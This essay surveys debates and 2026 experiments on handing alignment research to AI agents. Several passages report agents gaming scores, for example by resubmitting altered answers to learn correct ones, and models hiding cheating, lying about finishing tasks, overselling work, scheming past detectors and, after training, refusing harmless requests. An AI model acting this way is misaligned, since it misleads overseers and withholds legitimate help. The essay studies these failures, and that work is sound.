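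**Errors that shrink or grow.** Alignment may also be a matter of degree. Let e(n) be the size of the error in generation n, r the fraction of that error that the next generation inherits, and d the new error that each generation adds. Then

e(n+1) = r·e(n) + d.

If r is below 1, the error settles at d/(1−r), whatever its initial size. If r is 1, the error grows by d each generation. If r is above 1, it grows faster and faster without limit. In the table, the initial error is 10 and d is 1.

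| r | Error after 5 generations | Error after 20 generations | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.6 | 5.1 | settles at 5 |
| 0.95 | 12.3 | 16.4 | settles at 20 |
| 1 | 15 | 30 | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 22.2 | 125 | grows ever faster |

Christiano, Clymer and Greenblatt in effect believe that r is below 1 for systems that start out good enough, but the table shows that this may not keep the chain safe. If systems stop trying to correct themselves once their error exceeds 15, a chain that starts at 10 with r at 0.95 still passes that limit in generation 14. Each generation corrects part of the error it inherits but adds more than it removes. For the chain to stay safe, d/(1−r) has to be smaller than the error at which systems stop correcting themselves.

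Systems can also correct only the errors they can detect. Suppose each generation removes half of the visible error it inherits but none of the hidden error, then adds 1 of each kind. The visible error settles at 2, while the hidden error, starting from zero, reaches 20 after twenty generations. Anyone who looked only at the visible error would conclude the chain was stable. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) contains a formal result of this kind, in which a system's true score falls because the measure it improves differs from the real objective, even though the system never changes its goals.

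### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a language model can pick up a trait from another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a "student" model on these numbers. The student sometimes became fond of cats too, giving answers such as "Purrfect!" and naming the cat as its favourite animal.

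They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same year, Schrodi and colleagues found it in another small open model, Gemma-3-4B-it.

A short calculation shows how this can happen when the two models start out the same. Suppose the teacher is a slightly retrained copy of the student, and δ is the difference between their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let J describe how the student's outputs on the training data change when its weights change a little. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to

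δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²,

which is never negative. Learning to imitate the teacher on *any* data therefore tends to make the student more like the teacher in general. The calculation only illustrates the cat experiment, in which the teacher had special instructions instead of different weights. It also gives no such guarantee when the two models start from different weights.

Subliminal learning matters for a chain of AI generations because developers often train new models on the output of older ones. A fondness for cats is harmless, but a developer who searches the data for suspicious content and misses it might also miss a tendency to neglect safety checks. In the toy model, that tendency would be a hidden error that successors inherit. The same mechanism could also pass on good traits, including corrigibility, so the experiments don't show that drift will be harmful, only that reading the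 training data isn't enough to know what a successor will learn from it.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and adjusting a small number of additional ones. If that is right, a successor trained in the ordinary way might not inherit traits like this, and the danger would be smaller than it first seemed. But the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for outside customers, so it is less certain that the explanation also covers the results with OpenAI's models.

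### What a system can prove about its successor

If experiments can't rule out hidden errors, you might want a system to *prove* that its successor is trustworthy. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this, the *Löbian obstacle*. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their set-up as a chain of agents, each of which may act only if it can prove that the action achieves a certain goal. One of an agent's possible actions is to build another agent.

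Suppose the goal is safety and the successor uses the same formal system of proof as the agent that builds it. The first agent can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it has to prove in advance that

if the system proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

for every possible action. But Löb's theorem says that if a system like this can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The first agent would then be able to prove that *every* action is safe, including the most dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

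The agent can avoid this by building a successor with a weaker system of proof, which it can show to be reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. This is a serious problem for a plan in which each generation is supposed to improve on the last.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the difficulty comes from giving a successor general permission. An agent that checks a single proof doesn't have to trust everything its successor might conclude. One way out is therefore to forbid the successor from acting and have it only suggest proofs for the first agent to check. The successor would then resemble an AI system that assists human researchers rather than one that has taken over from them. The paper also discusses two constructions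 by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which an endless chain of agents can justify building each other without ever falling below a certain level of reasoning power.

Later researchers tried changing the rules of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves. It presents two logics that avoid the obstacle and describe human-like knowledge and belief reasonably well. *The Self-Improvement Problem* still lists the obstacle among the difficulties agents face in delegating safely to more capable successors.

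The obstacle doesn't settle whether people should hand over alignment research, because nobody expects a formal proof to justify handing it to a language model. People would rely on tests and arguments that the model is probably safe. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that modern AI systems rely on statistical learning instead of logic. It adds that a proof about the real world has to assume how likely various situations are, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Human researchers also train competent students without being able to prove their own reasoning sound.

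### Yudkowsky's question to Clymer

People would have to train systems to have good judgement, and Yudkowsky doubts that they can. In comments under an earlier essay by Clymer, he asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI whose arguments they would be justified in trusting. Suppose a foundation expects dangerous AI to arrive later than it will, and the judges of its essay contest always give the prize to someone who says there is even less to worry about. An AI trained on their verdicts will learn to reassure them. Training works well when people can recognise a solution, but these judges can't recognise a sound argument about AI risk.

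Clymer first replied with a thought experiment in which humans build an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky doing three months of work. Copies of that AI then build one that simulates six months of his work, copies of that one build one that simulates twelve, and so on up to many decades. Each step is small, and each simulated Yudkowsky would watch for errors in the next. The main danger would be that one of them was only pretending to be faithful, so Clymer thought humans should concentrate on preventing that.

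Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to simulate him could already reflect on itself and become dangerous, so the plan would fail at the first step. Clymer said he wouldn't be surprised if that happened by default, but that researchers could study it and learn to avoid it. Another commenter asked what researchers would do when they caught an AI scheming, since training it to stop might only teach it to hide its thoughts better. Someone suggested using the scheming detector to choose between training methods and never training against it directly. This should help, because a test that plays no part in training is much harder to fool, but researchers could still choose a method that only makes AIs better at lying.

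Another objection was that some work can't be divided up. Ten people with three months each can't always do what one person can do in thirty, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Clymer conceded that his scheme was probably very inefficient and said he had only meant to illustrate how trust could pass from one generation to the next.

In his follow-up essay, Clymer proposed "training for truth-seeking". People would reward agents for how they reach conclusions rather than for the conclusions themselves, for example for changing their minds when the evidence changes and for identifying important uncertainties. The training questions would be ones on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Clymer compared the graders to the sweepers in curling, who help the stone keep sliding in the right direction but don't place it on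 the target. Several agents trained in slightly different ways would then debate important questions and give joint advice.

Like Carlsmith, Clymer would test the method on later events and discoveries that developers had kept out of the training data. This is a good partial answer to Yudkowsky, because the judges' mistakes don't matter when the answers are known, but conceptual alignment research has few known answers. Clymer also admits that his method fails if agents are badly misaligned, for instance if their real goal is human approval. Such an agent would seek the truth only as long as doing so won approval.

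One of Clymer's critics argued that graders would reward agents for *looking* careful and open-minded, so the graders would get work with mistakes that are hard to spot. Clymer replied that agents trained to find subtle mistakes would find the ones in their own work, at least those that humans could have found. The critic also objected to dividing agents into those that scheme and those that earnestly do their job, because many might have unclear aims, or aims that change with their surroundings, as when a person gives up law to become a monk. Clymer said that human institutions contain many such people and still tend to improve over time. The critic answered that we know a lot about how people change but very little about how AI systems might.

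The discussion ended without agreement. Both sides accept that the plan requires agents that aren't badly misaligned to begin with. Clymer believes researchers can build such agents by experiment, and one commenter guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well, could reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic thought real progress would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and saw little reason to expect ordinary experiments to provide it.

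### Handing over without being sure

Developers might have to decide before anyone settles this. Greenblatt thinks they are unlikely ever to be justifiably confident that deferring to AI systems will go well. He thinks they should compare deferring with the alternatives, and defer once they think the systems would do better than humans could in the time left. He thinks it could make sense to defer even to systems that are probably scheming if there were very little time. The conditions are therefore ones he would like met before a handoff, but a developer under enough pressure might go ahead without them.

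He thinks the main danger depends on how careful the developer is. For a typical company that defers to fairly weak systems, he expects somewhat more risk from systems that lack judgement, competence or sufficient alignment than from scheming. For a company that tries hard and has months to spare, he thinks most of the remaining risk comes from scheming, because it is the hardest problem to rule out.

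Even good systems can only help if people listen to them. Part of their job would be to keep checking whether the handoff is going well and to bring humans back in if it isn't. They might also advise the company to slow down, but Greenblatt worries that its leaders would refuse. Some leaders might prefer a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% risk that AI takes over, to a 20% chance of building it with no takeover risk. Corrigible systems might then obey and continue at full speed.

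## Whether people can still tell good alignment research from bad

If people can tell good alignment research from bad, they can reject the bad work and train AI systems to produce more good work. Otherwise, more research may only make them more confident. Leike and Christiano expect checking research to remain much easier than doing it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks people usually can't judge expert work unless they are nearly experts themselves.

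### Checking and producing

In December 2022, Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could leave most of the research to AI systems and spend their own time evaluating it, even if the systems were somewhat worse at research than people are.

Computer science has an exact version of this claim. Anyone can quickly check a completed sudoku, but solving a very large one may take extremely long. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a "yes" answer given the right evidence. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some answers are easy to check but hard to find.

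Leike finds the same pattern in less formal settings. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can compare smartphones without knowing how to build one. Where buyers can't judge a product, many bad ones are sold. His example is nutritional supplements, because finding out what a pill contains takes expensive laboratory equipment.

Peer review is Leike's closest comparison to alignment research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while its four reviewers might spend 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on the papers with the top ratings. Leike considers this agreement remarkably high for so little effort.

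The 77% is less impressive than it sounds, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of the papers. Two committees deciding at random would agree

0.25² + 0.75² ≈ 63%

of the time. At 77% agreement, only 54% of the papers that one committee accepts would also get past the other. Reviewers can recognise some good work, but luck decides many of the other cases. Agreement also doesn't show that the reviewers are right, since both committees may share a blind spot.

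Leike doesn't claim that these examples prove anything about alignment research, but he repeats that if evaluating such research were no easier than producing it, human researchers would be in trouble too.

Christiano similarly argues that in nearly all research, work is easier to evaluate than to produce. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one, and testing a computer chip is much easier than building it. He thinks the same is true of philosophy and alignment, though he grants the evidence there is less objective. Wentworth answers that people without expertise often don't know what to ask. Someone who can't program can see whether a program runs, but may not think to ask whether other programmers could understand and change it.

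In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth's best guess is that he and Christiano are divided by their views of how easy verification is. He writes that if he came to share Christiano's view on this, most of his other views about AI would come to resemble Christiano's too.

### Clients and experts

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), Wentworth compares developers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some transparent. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, but the client knows too little about lines and colours to understand him and concludes that it must be possible in principle.

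A client like this may also hire the wrong expert. Wentworth cites the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who wrote that people without taste can't tell from a portfolio whether a designer is good. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose which of an AI system's answers to reward.

In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan, and it answers yes. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Their boss concludes that they can trust the answer, but the model is only predicting what text usually follows such a question, which has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment research to spot this particular mistake, but he thinks real mistakes will be subtler. The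 example is dated because developers now train models to answer questions rather than just continue text. But a test that only rules out deception would still miss a model that is wrong without being deceptive.

The client in these cases doesn't know that anything has gone wrong, so trial and error can't help. A better interface might help, as it did for pilots of one aircraft who kept retracting the landing gear by accident because its lever looked just like the flap lever beside it. A small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. But the designer of an interface for alignment research would have to know which mistakes to prevent, which again takes expertise.

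Wentworth therefore mainly advises people who hope to outsource alignment research to learn more about alignment themselves, especially the problems they expect with systems smarter than humans. He thinks partial knowledge usually helps, so they don't need to become full experts before AI systems are of any use to them.

One reviewer of the essay thought it was too hard on the people it criticises. The reviewer argued that a careful client can learn something from an expert, because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, and that developers could train an AI system to explain its answers as usefully as possible. But the reviewer also noted that people couldn't directly test whether this skill at explaining carried over to alignment research, and that a reckless company might ask its own AI for advice and follow a reckless plan.

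Companies often outsource intellectual work, but Wentworth thinks that in many common cases the person delegating the work could have done it themselves. Researchers could also do most of today's alignment experiments themselves. His comparison with an ignorant client is therefore weak for work that researchers already do well, but much stronger for superintelligence, where nobody has the relevant experience yet.

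### How accurate a judge has to be

Some critics of automated alignment research argue that, of all the ten-page proposals that would convince a human reader, only a tiny fraction would also be correct, because correctness is a demanding extra condition. A defender of checking such proposals replied that the same is true of proposals by human authors, who do sometimes write good ones. Authors don't choose at random among all convincing documents. On this view, fooling the reader is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but it soon becomes harder as reviews get longer and include well-informed critics.

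When few proposals are good, a judge has to reject nearly all the bad ones for most of the approved proposals to be good. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 proposals are good, and a judge approves 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The judge approves 90 good proposals and 495 bad ones, so only about 15% of the approved proposals are good. A much stricter judge that approves 10% of the good ones and 0.01% of the bad ones would approve ten good proposals and about one bad one.

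Leike made the same point in a discussion of his views, saying that approving a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one because developers can use more computing power to generate more proposals. But the calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay constant, and they may change if developers train AI systems on the judge's verdicts.

In the same discussion, Leike distinguished a strong version of his claim from a weak one. The strong version is that people without AI help would accept no bad alignment proposals, in which case ordinary training on human feedback would be enough to build the first automated alignment researcher. He thought this version was probably false, though he wasn't certain. The weak version is that people with AI help are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was generally optimistic about that.

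Checking work is usually easier than producing it, but deliberate deception could reverse this. Leike notes that someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. If people suspect that a piece of code is dangerous, they can't safely run it to find out, and rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw. Honest mistakes can also be hard to find. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the error.

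### A score, an experiment or an argument

Some kinds of alignment research are easier to check than others. Carlsmith distinguishes three broad classes by how people evaluate the work.

| Class | What people ask | Alignment tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Did the score improve? | Making a model flatter users less on a fixed test; reducing how often it cheats; getting more out of a strong model with a weak supervisor |
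| "Normal science" | Was the experiment sound? Does the explanation fit the data and predict new results? | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned in other ways; tracing the internal steps that lead to a false answer; testing whether auditors can find a hidden objective |
| "Conceptual research" | Is the argument convincing? | Defining what an agent is; identifying new ways AI could become dangerous; developing an oversight method that nobody can test yet; writing an overall safety case |

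A single project can involve all of these. Carlsmith cites experiments by Baker and colleagues (2025), who trained a model not to express bad intentions in its chain of thought. The training hid the model's cheating but didn't remove it. A count of the expressed bad intentions would have shown improvement, but the researchers found that this was misleading because they also measured the cheating. Until someone can test a much more capable model, predicting whether the same thing would happen depends partly on argument.

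Research can also move from one class to another. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, although it was a huge conceptual advance, because people could check it with mathematics and experiments. Early proposals for scalable oversight were conceptual at first, but more capable models have since made some of them testable. Formal work may belong partly to both classes. Mathematicians can check a theorem about agents, but they can't prove that its definition of an agent is the right one.

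Carlsmith thinks scientific work is harder to judge where experiments are difficult, as in economics. Experiments also help settle disputes among people who can't judge an idea on its merits. Geologists could keep collecting evidence for plate tectonics until the doubters gave in, but a philosopher with a good argument can't do that.

Alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is any good, so Carlsmith asks whose standard an AI at the level of top human experts would have to meet. Yudkowsky notes that people have spent ten years failing to work out whether he or Christiano is right about alignment, although both are human and, he says, honest. He expects the arguments of AI systems that may be lying to be even harder to judge. He makes an exception for research on models' internal workings, because people can see whether the results are good.

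Carlsmith is less pessimistic, since developers only need people to agree on which work is good, not on which conclusions are true. He finds current models helpful on conceptual questions, and conceptual research doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. However, he still thinks it is the hardest kind of research to judge.

### Checking that nothing is missing

Wentworth objected to this classification in a discussion of Carlsmith's essay. He had wanted to know how long certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed after release. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. Repeating both measurements would only have confirmed both numbers. He thought the one-millisecond figure came from measuring how quickly the chemicals disappear from the gap between the cells and assuming that reabsorption removes most of them.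 In his view they mostly drift away, so the researchers weren't actually measuring reabsorption. Noticing this takes conceptual thinking, even in ordinary biology.

Carlsmith agreed that scientists constantly need such thinking, but his classes depend on how people evaluate a claim, not on the thinking needed to come up with it. If an AI system suggested that one of the measurements rested on a false assumption, biologists could probably test the suggestion.

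Wentworth then objected more specifically that when you ask an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea, you can usually check its answer if it names one, but not if it says that nothing is missing. He said that language models had already failed to mention a basic confusion in an idea he had shown them.

Computer science has a similar asymmetry. You can prove that a puzzle has a solution by showing one, but to prove that it has none you may have to rule out every possibility. Likewise, a reviewer can show that a safety case is flawed by pointing to a single flaw, but may have to rule out every possible flaw to show that it is sound.

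An AI reviewer's approval still has some value if people know how often the reviewer catches real flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of papers have a serious flaw and the reviewer never reports a false one. If it catches 60% of the flawed papers, a paper it approves has a 21% chance of being flawed. If it catches only 10%, the chance is about 38%, barely lower than before the review. People can estimate the catch rate by testing the reviewer on known errors, but the rate may be lower for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

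Carlsmith replied that, unless the AI system is scheming, other fields have the same problem. A company can ask for a new model design and measure whether it makes training more efficient, but it can't verify that the system had no better idea. Companies have strong reasons to get better suggestions from their systems, and he saw no special reason this would be harder in alignment research that people can test.

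Wentworth roughly agreed. He expected that if heavy reinforcement learning didn't make AI systems good at conceptual work, it wouldn't make them very good at normal science either. But he thought this left open which methods would. Very different methods might produce systems unlike today's language models, and other expectations about AI could then be wrong too.

Carlsmith's reply convincingly answers the claim that alignment research is uniquely hard to automate, but it does less to address the higher stakes of missing a flaw in a safety case.

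Another participant suggested two less demanding goals. An AI system could raise every problem it knows about, or be not much worse than human researchers at raising important problems. Neither would guarantee that no problem is missed, but human reviewers can't guarantee that either.

### Faults in current AI research

Today's AI systems often make their work look better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite both studies of convincing but false mathematical proofs and Greenblatt's 2026 observation that models oversell incomplete work. They add that this behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks.

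Their most striking figures come from impossible coding tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. The figures measure different kinds of behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest. Newer models may behave differently.

False claims are easy to count when tasks are known to be impossible, because every claim of success is false. In real research, nobody knows beforehand which tasks are impossible. Suppose a system receives 100 research tasks, of which 80 are possible, and it completes and honestly reports all 80. If it also claims success on 29% of the other 20, about 7% of its claimed successes are false. If half of the tasks are impossible, that share rises to about 22%. A system with a good record on routine work could therefore be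 much less reliable on difficult alignment questions, even if it claims success on impossible tasks at the same rate.

### AI help in judging

AI systems could make up for some of the expertise that human judges lack. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people who could read a model's criticisms found 50% more flaws than people working without them, even though the model wasn't better than humans at the task. Leike found the result surprisingly strong, but thought this might be because the people hadn't been very careful, or because even fairly weak models are good at noticing random flaws. The task wasn't hard for humans, so the experiment shows that AI criticism can make up for limited attention, but not that it can make up for a lack of expertise.

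OpenAI also tried to measure how much its models left out. Researchers trained a model to tell good answers from flawed ones, then compared how well it did this with how well it pointed out the flaws when asked for criticism. A model that can recognise a flawed answer but doesn't say what is wrong with it has useful knowledge that people aren't getting. The gap between the two abilities was surprisingly small, and the researchers later struggled to find a clear example of the problem in simple tasks. But the gap didn't shrink as models got larger, which Leike found worrying.

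This measurement partly addresses Wentworth's worry about an AI reviewer that reports no omissions. A small gap suggests that the model reports most of the flaws it can recognise. The measurement doesn't cover flaws that the model can't recognise, and researchers can train the model to recognise those only if someone can label examples of them.

Other methods divide the judge's task into smaller pieces or have AI systems debate the research. Carlsmith doubts that either would let a large team of average online gig workers evaluate new research in string theory, however many AI debates they listened to. Human string theorists might be in the same position if AI systems produced superhuman work. But he expects research at the level of top human experts to be substantially easier to judge, and an alignment MVP requires only that level. In 2020 the research organisation Ought also found that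 splitting coding tasks into parts was less efficient than having one person do the whole task.

The evidence for AI-assisted judging is therefore best where people could have done the job themselves with more time or care.

### What people can check now

People can already check several kinds of alignment research reasonably well. They can rerun a fixed test, verify a proof, repeat an experiment, or alter part of a model to see whether an explanation of its behaviour predicts the result. They still have to look for cheating and sabotage, but they can check whether a training method reduces flattery without relying on the claims of the AI that did the research, by using a test that the AI never saw.

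Interpretations of experiments are harder to check. Experts who know a question well can often tell whether a conclusion follows from the data, but checking may take almost as much time and knowledge as doing the research. This limits how much automation can speed up the research, even when the experts judge well.

Nobody has shown that people can reliably judge an AI system's choice of research directions, its list of possible dangers, or its claim that a safety case leaves out nothing important. AI help might eventually make this possible, and people may learn more about alignment in the meantime. Until then, Leike's rule is to mistrust what an automated researcher produces and discard whatever people can't rigorously evaluate. The rule would let developers use much of the automated experimental work, but very little automated reasoning about what the experiments mean for the next system.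 It also doesn't protect people who, like Wentworth's client, don't know which work they can't evaluate.

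## What automated alignment researchers have achieved so far

In two experiments from 2026, Claude agents did almost all the work on alignment problems with measurable results. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme chose the problems and how to score the results. One team of agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weak supervisor. Other teams trained models to deceive people less, flatter them less or leak less private information.

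### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may soon have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers can imitate this with weak-to-strong supervision, in which they train a large model on labels from a smaller one that is often wrong. They score a method by Leike's "performance gap recovered" (PGR), which reaches 1 when the method closes the whole gap between the small model's performance and that of the large model trained on correct labels.

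In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a small open model with about half a billion parameters, and the student had about four billion. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

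Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the announcement on the company's website, calls this a dramatic improvement on the human result. It is, but the humans and the agents had different tasks. The humans tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the code for the old ones. The agents also had more time. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of what the agents spent. The comparison therefore shows that agents can supply a lot of cheap, effective research labour, but not that an hour of their work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's.

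Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and shared findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents concentrated on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. More detailed guidance seemed to hurt performance in early trials, both when agents had to follow a fixed workflow and when they worked from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written.

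One method the agents found keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the strong model's representation of the text, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues found the solutions understandable and spent far less time checking them than they would have needed to invent them. This supports Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it, at least for research whose results can be scored. Wen and colleagues expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that people can't easily verify.

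### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In a second task, which was to check answers to maths problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they didn't need the teacher.
- In a third task, which was to check computer programs, they worked out which model had written each program and which models were right more often. They also simply ran the programs to see whether they worked.
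- They trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next.
- They changed a single answer, submitted the test again and watched whether the score rose, which told them the correct answer. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this. When they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of research. The team therefore had the agents optimise only on the chat task, which was harder to game.

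Researchers often try to catch such shortcuts with test questions from a different source than the training data. This check failed here because the shortcuts in the maths and programming tasks also worked on the new questions. A team that relied on it would have believed the agents had solved the problem.

It is therefore unclear how much of the 0.97 is real. Reading off five answers can't explain much of it, since they would add at most half a percentage point of accuracy on a test of 1,000 questions. Keeping the luckiest models may have added more. The best evidence that the agents found something useful is that their top method also worked on the maths and programming tasks, where the researchers adjusted its settings but not the method. Another method worked for maths but not for programming. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for programs.

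The researchers also tried one of the better methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task, in Anthropic's own training system for Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. The Decoder reported in the headline of *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* that the results "vanished in production". Wen and colleagues suspect that the fault was partly theirs, because the method requires a measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, and they tried only one simple measure. A single attempt can't show that such methods fail on large models, which are the ones that matter for the plan, but the researchers have yet to show that one works there.

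### Ten known alignment failures

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues gave agents a broader set of problems. They chose ten well-known alignment failures for which researchers already had benchmarks, and had the agents reduce each one in a small open model. The work went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the research literature and wrote a summary of each relevant method.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the results so far, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper. It had to write this paper before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
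3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or trained on a stronger model's answers. Another monitor checked that the paper matched the code.
4. The agent trained the model for about thirty minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.
5. The agent posted the result for the others to see and began again, for up to 48 hours.

The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't read off the correct answers as Wen's agents had.

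For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that a method closed:

c = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of c over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if c is zero on even one of them. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scores 0, while one that closes 50% on all three scores 50%.

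The table gives the agents' best result for each failure, as Anthropic reported it, and the best human proposal's result where there was one. The human scores don't account for any loss of general ability.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by agents | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
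| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | none |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
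| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | none |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | none |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

These percentages are weak evidence of which failures are easy to fix in general, because the benchmarks and models differ from row to row. For example, the 96% for reward hacking means that one two-billion-parameter model got a nearly perfect score on one set of tests.

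### How far the fixes carried over

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. Models trained with the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On Petri, an automated audit of the kind Leike relies on, the trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure.

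These results depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap. On two similar benchmarks that they hadn't optimised, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three teams that each optimised a single jailbreak benchmark got similarly poor results on other benchmarks. Optimising several benchmarks together worked much better, but somebody had to know which ones to combine.

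A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean a safer model. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the rankings, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The winners were therefore about as safe as the methods near the middle. The worst deception method they audited scored 8.1, which is less safe than the untrained model, even though it slightly improved the benchmark score. Chen and colleagues warn that eight methods are too few to show a general pattern. They suggest that the benchmarks may have reached their limit, that such small models may not be able to get much safer, or that progress continues but more slowly.

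The fixes also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points for five of the failures. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In a larger test, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The agents improved both models on all ten, and fixing one failure rarely made another much worse. But most of the highest-scoring attempts made the models refuse harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and set up a check for it, which accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model. The top attempt on that model scored 48, and the best one that passed the checks scored 22. If the researchers hadn't anticipated this shortcut,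 the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress.

### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, and the average was 2.5 years. They proposed 30 ideas and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the idea had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

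The human researchers couldn't see any results or revise their proposals, a serious disadvantage when failing one benchmark means a score of zero. The agents tried about 150 methods for most of the failures and kept the best. This also inflates their scores, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a standard error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. An error of that size would matter for sycophancy, where the agents were only 14 points ahead, but hardly for jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison either.

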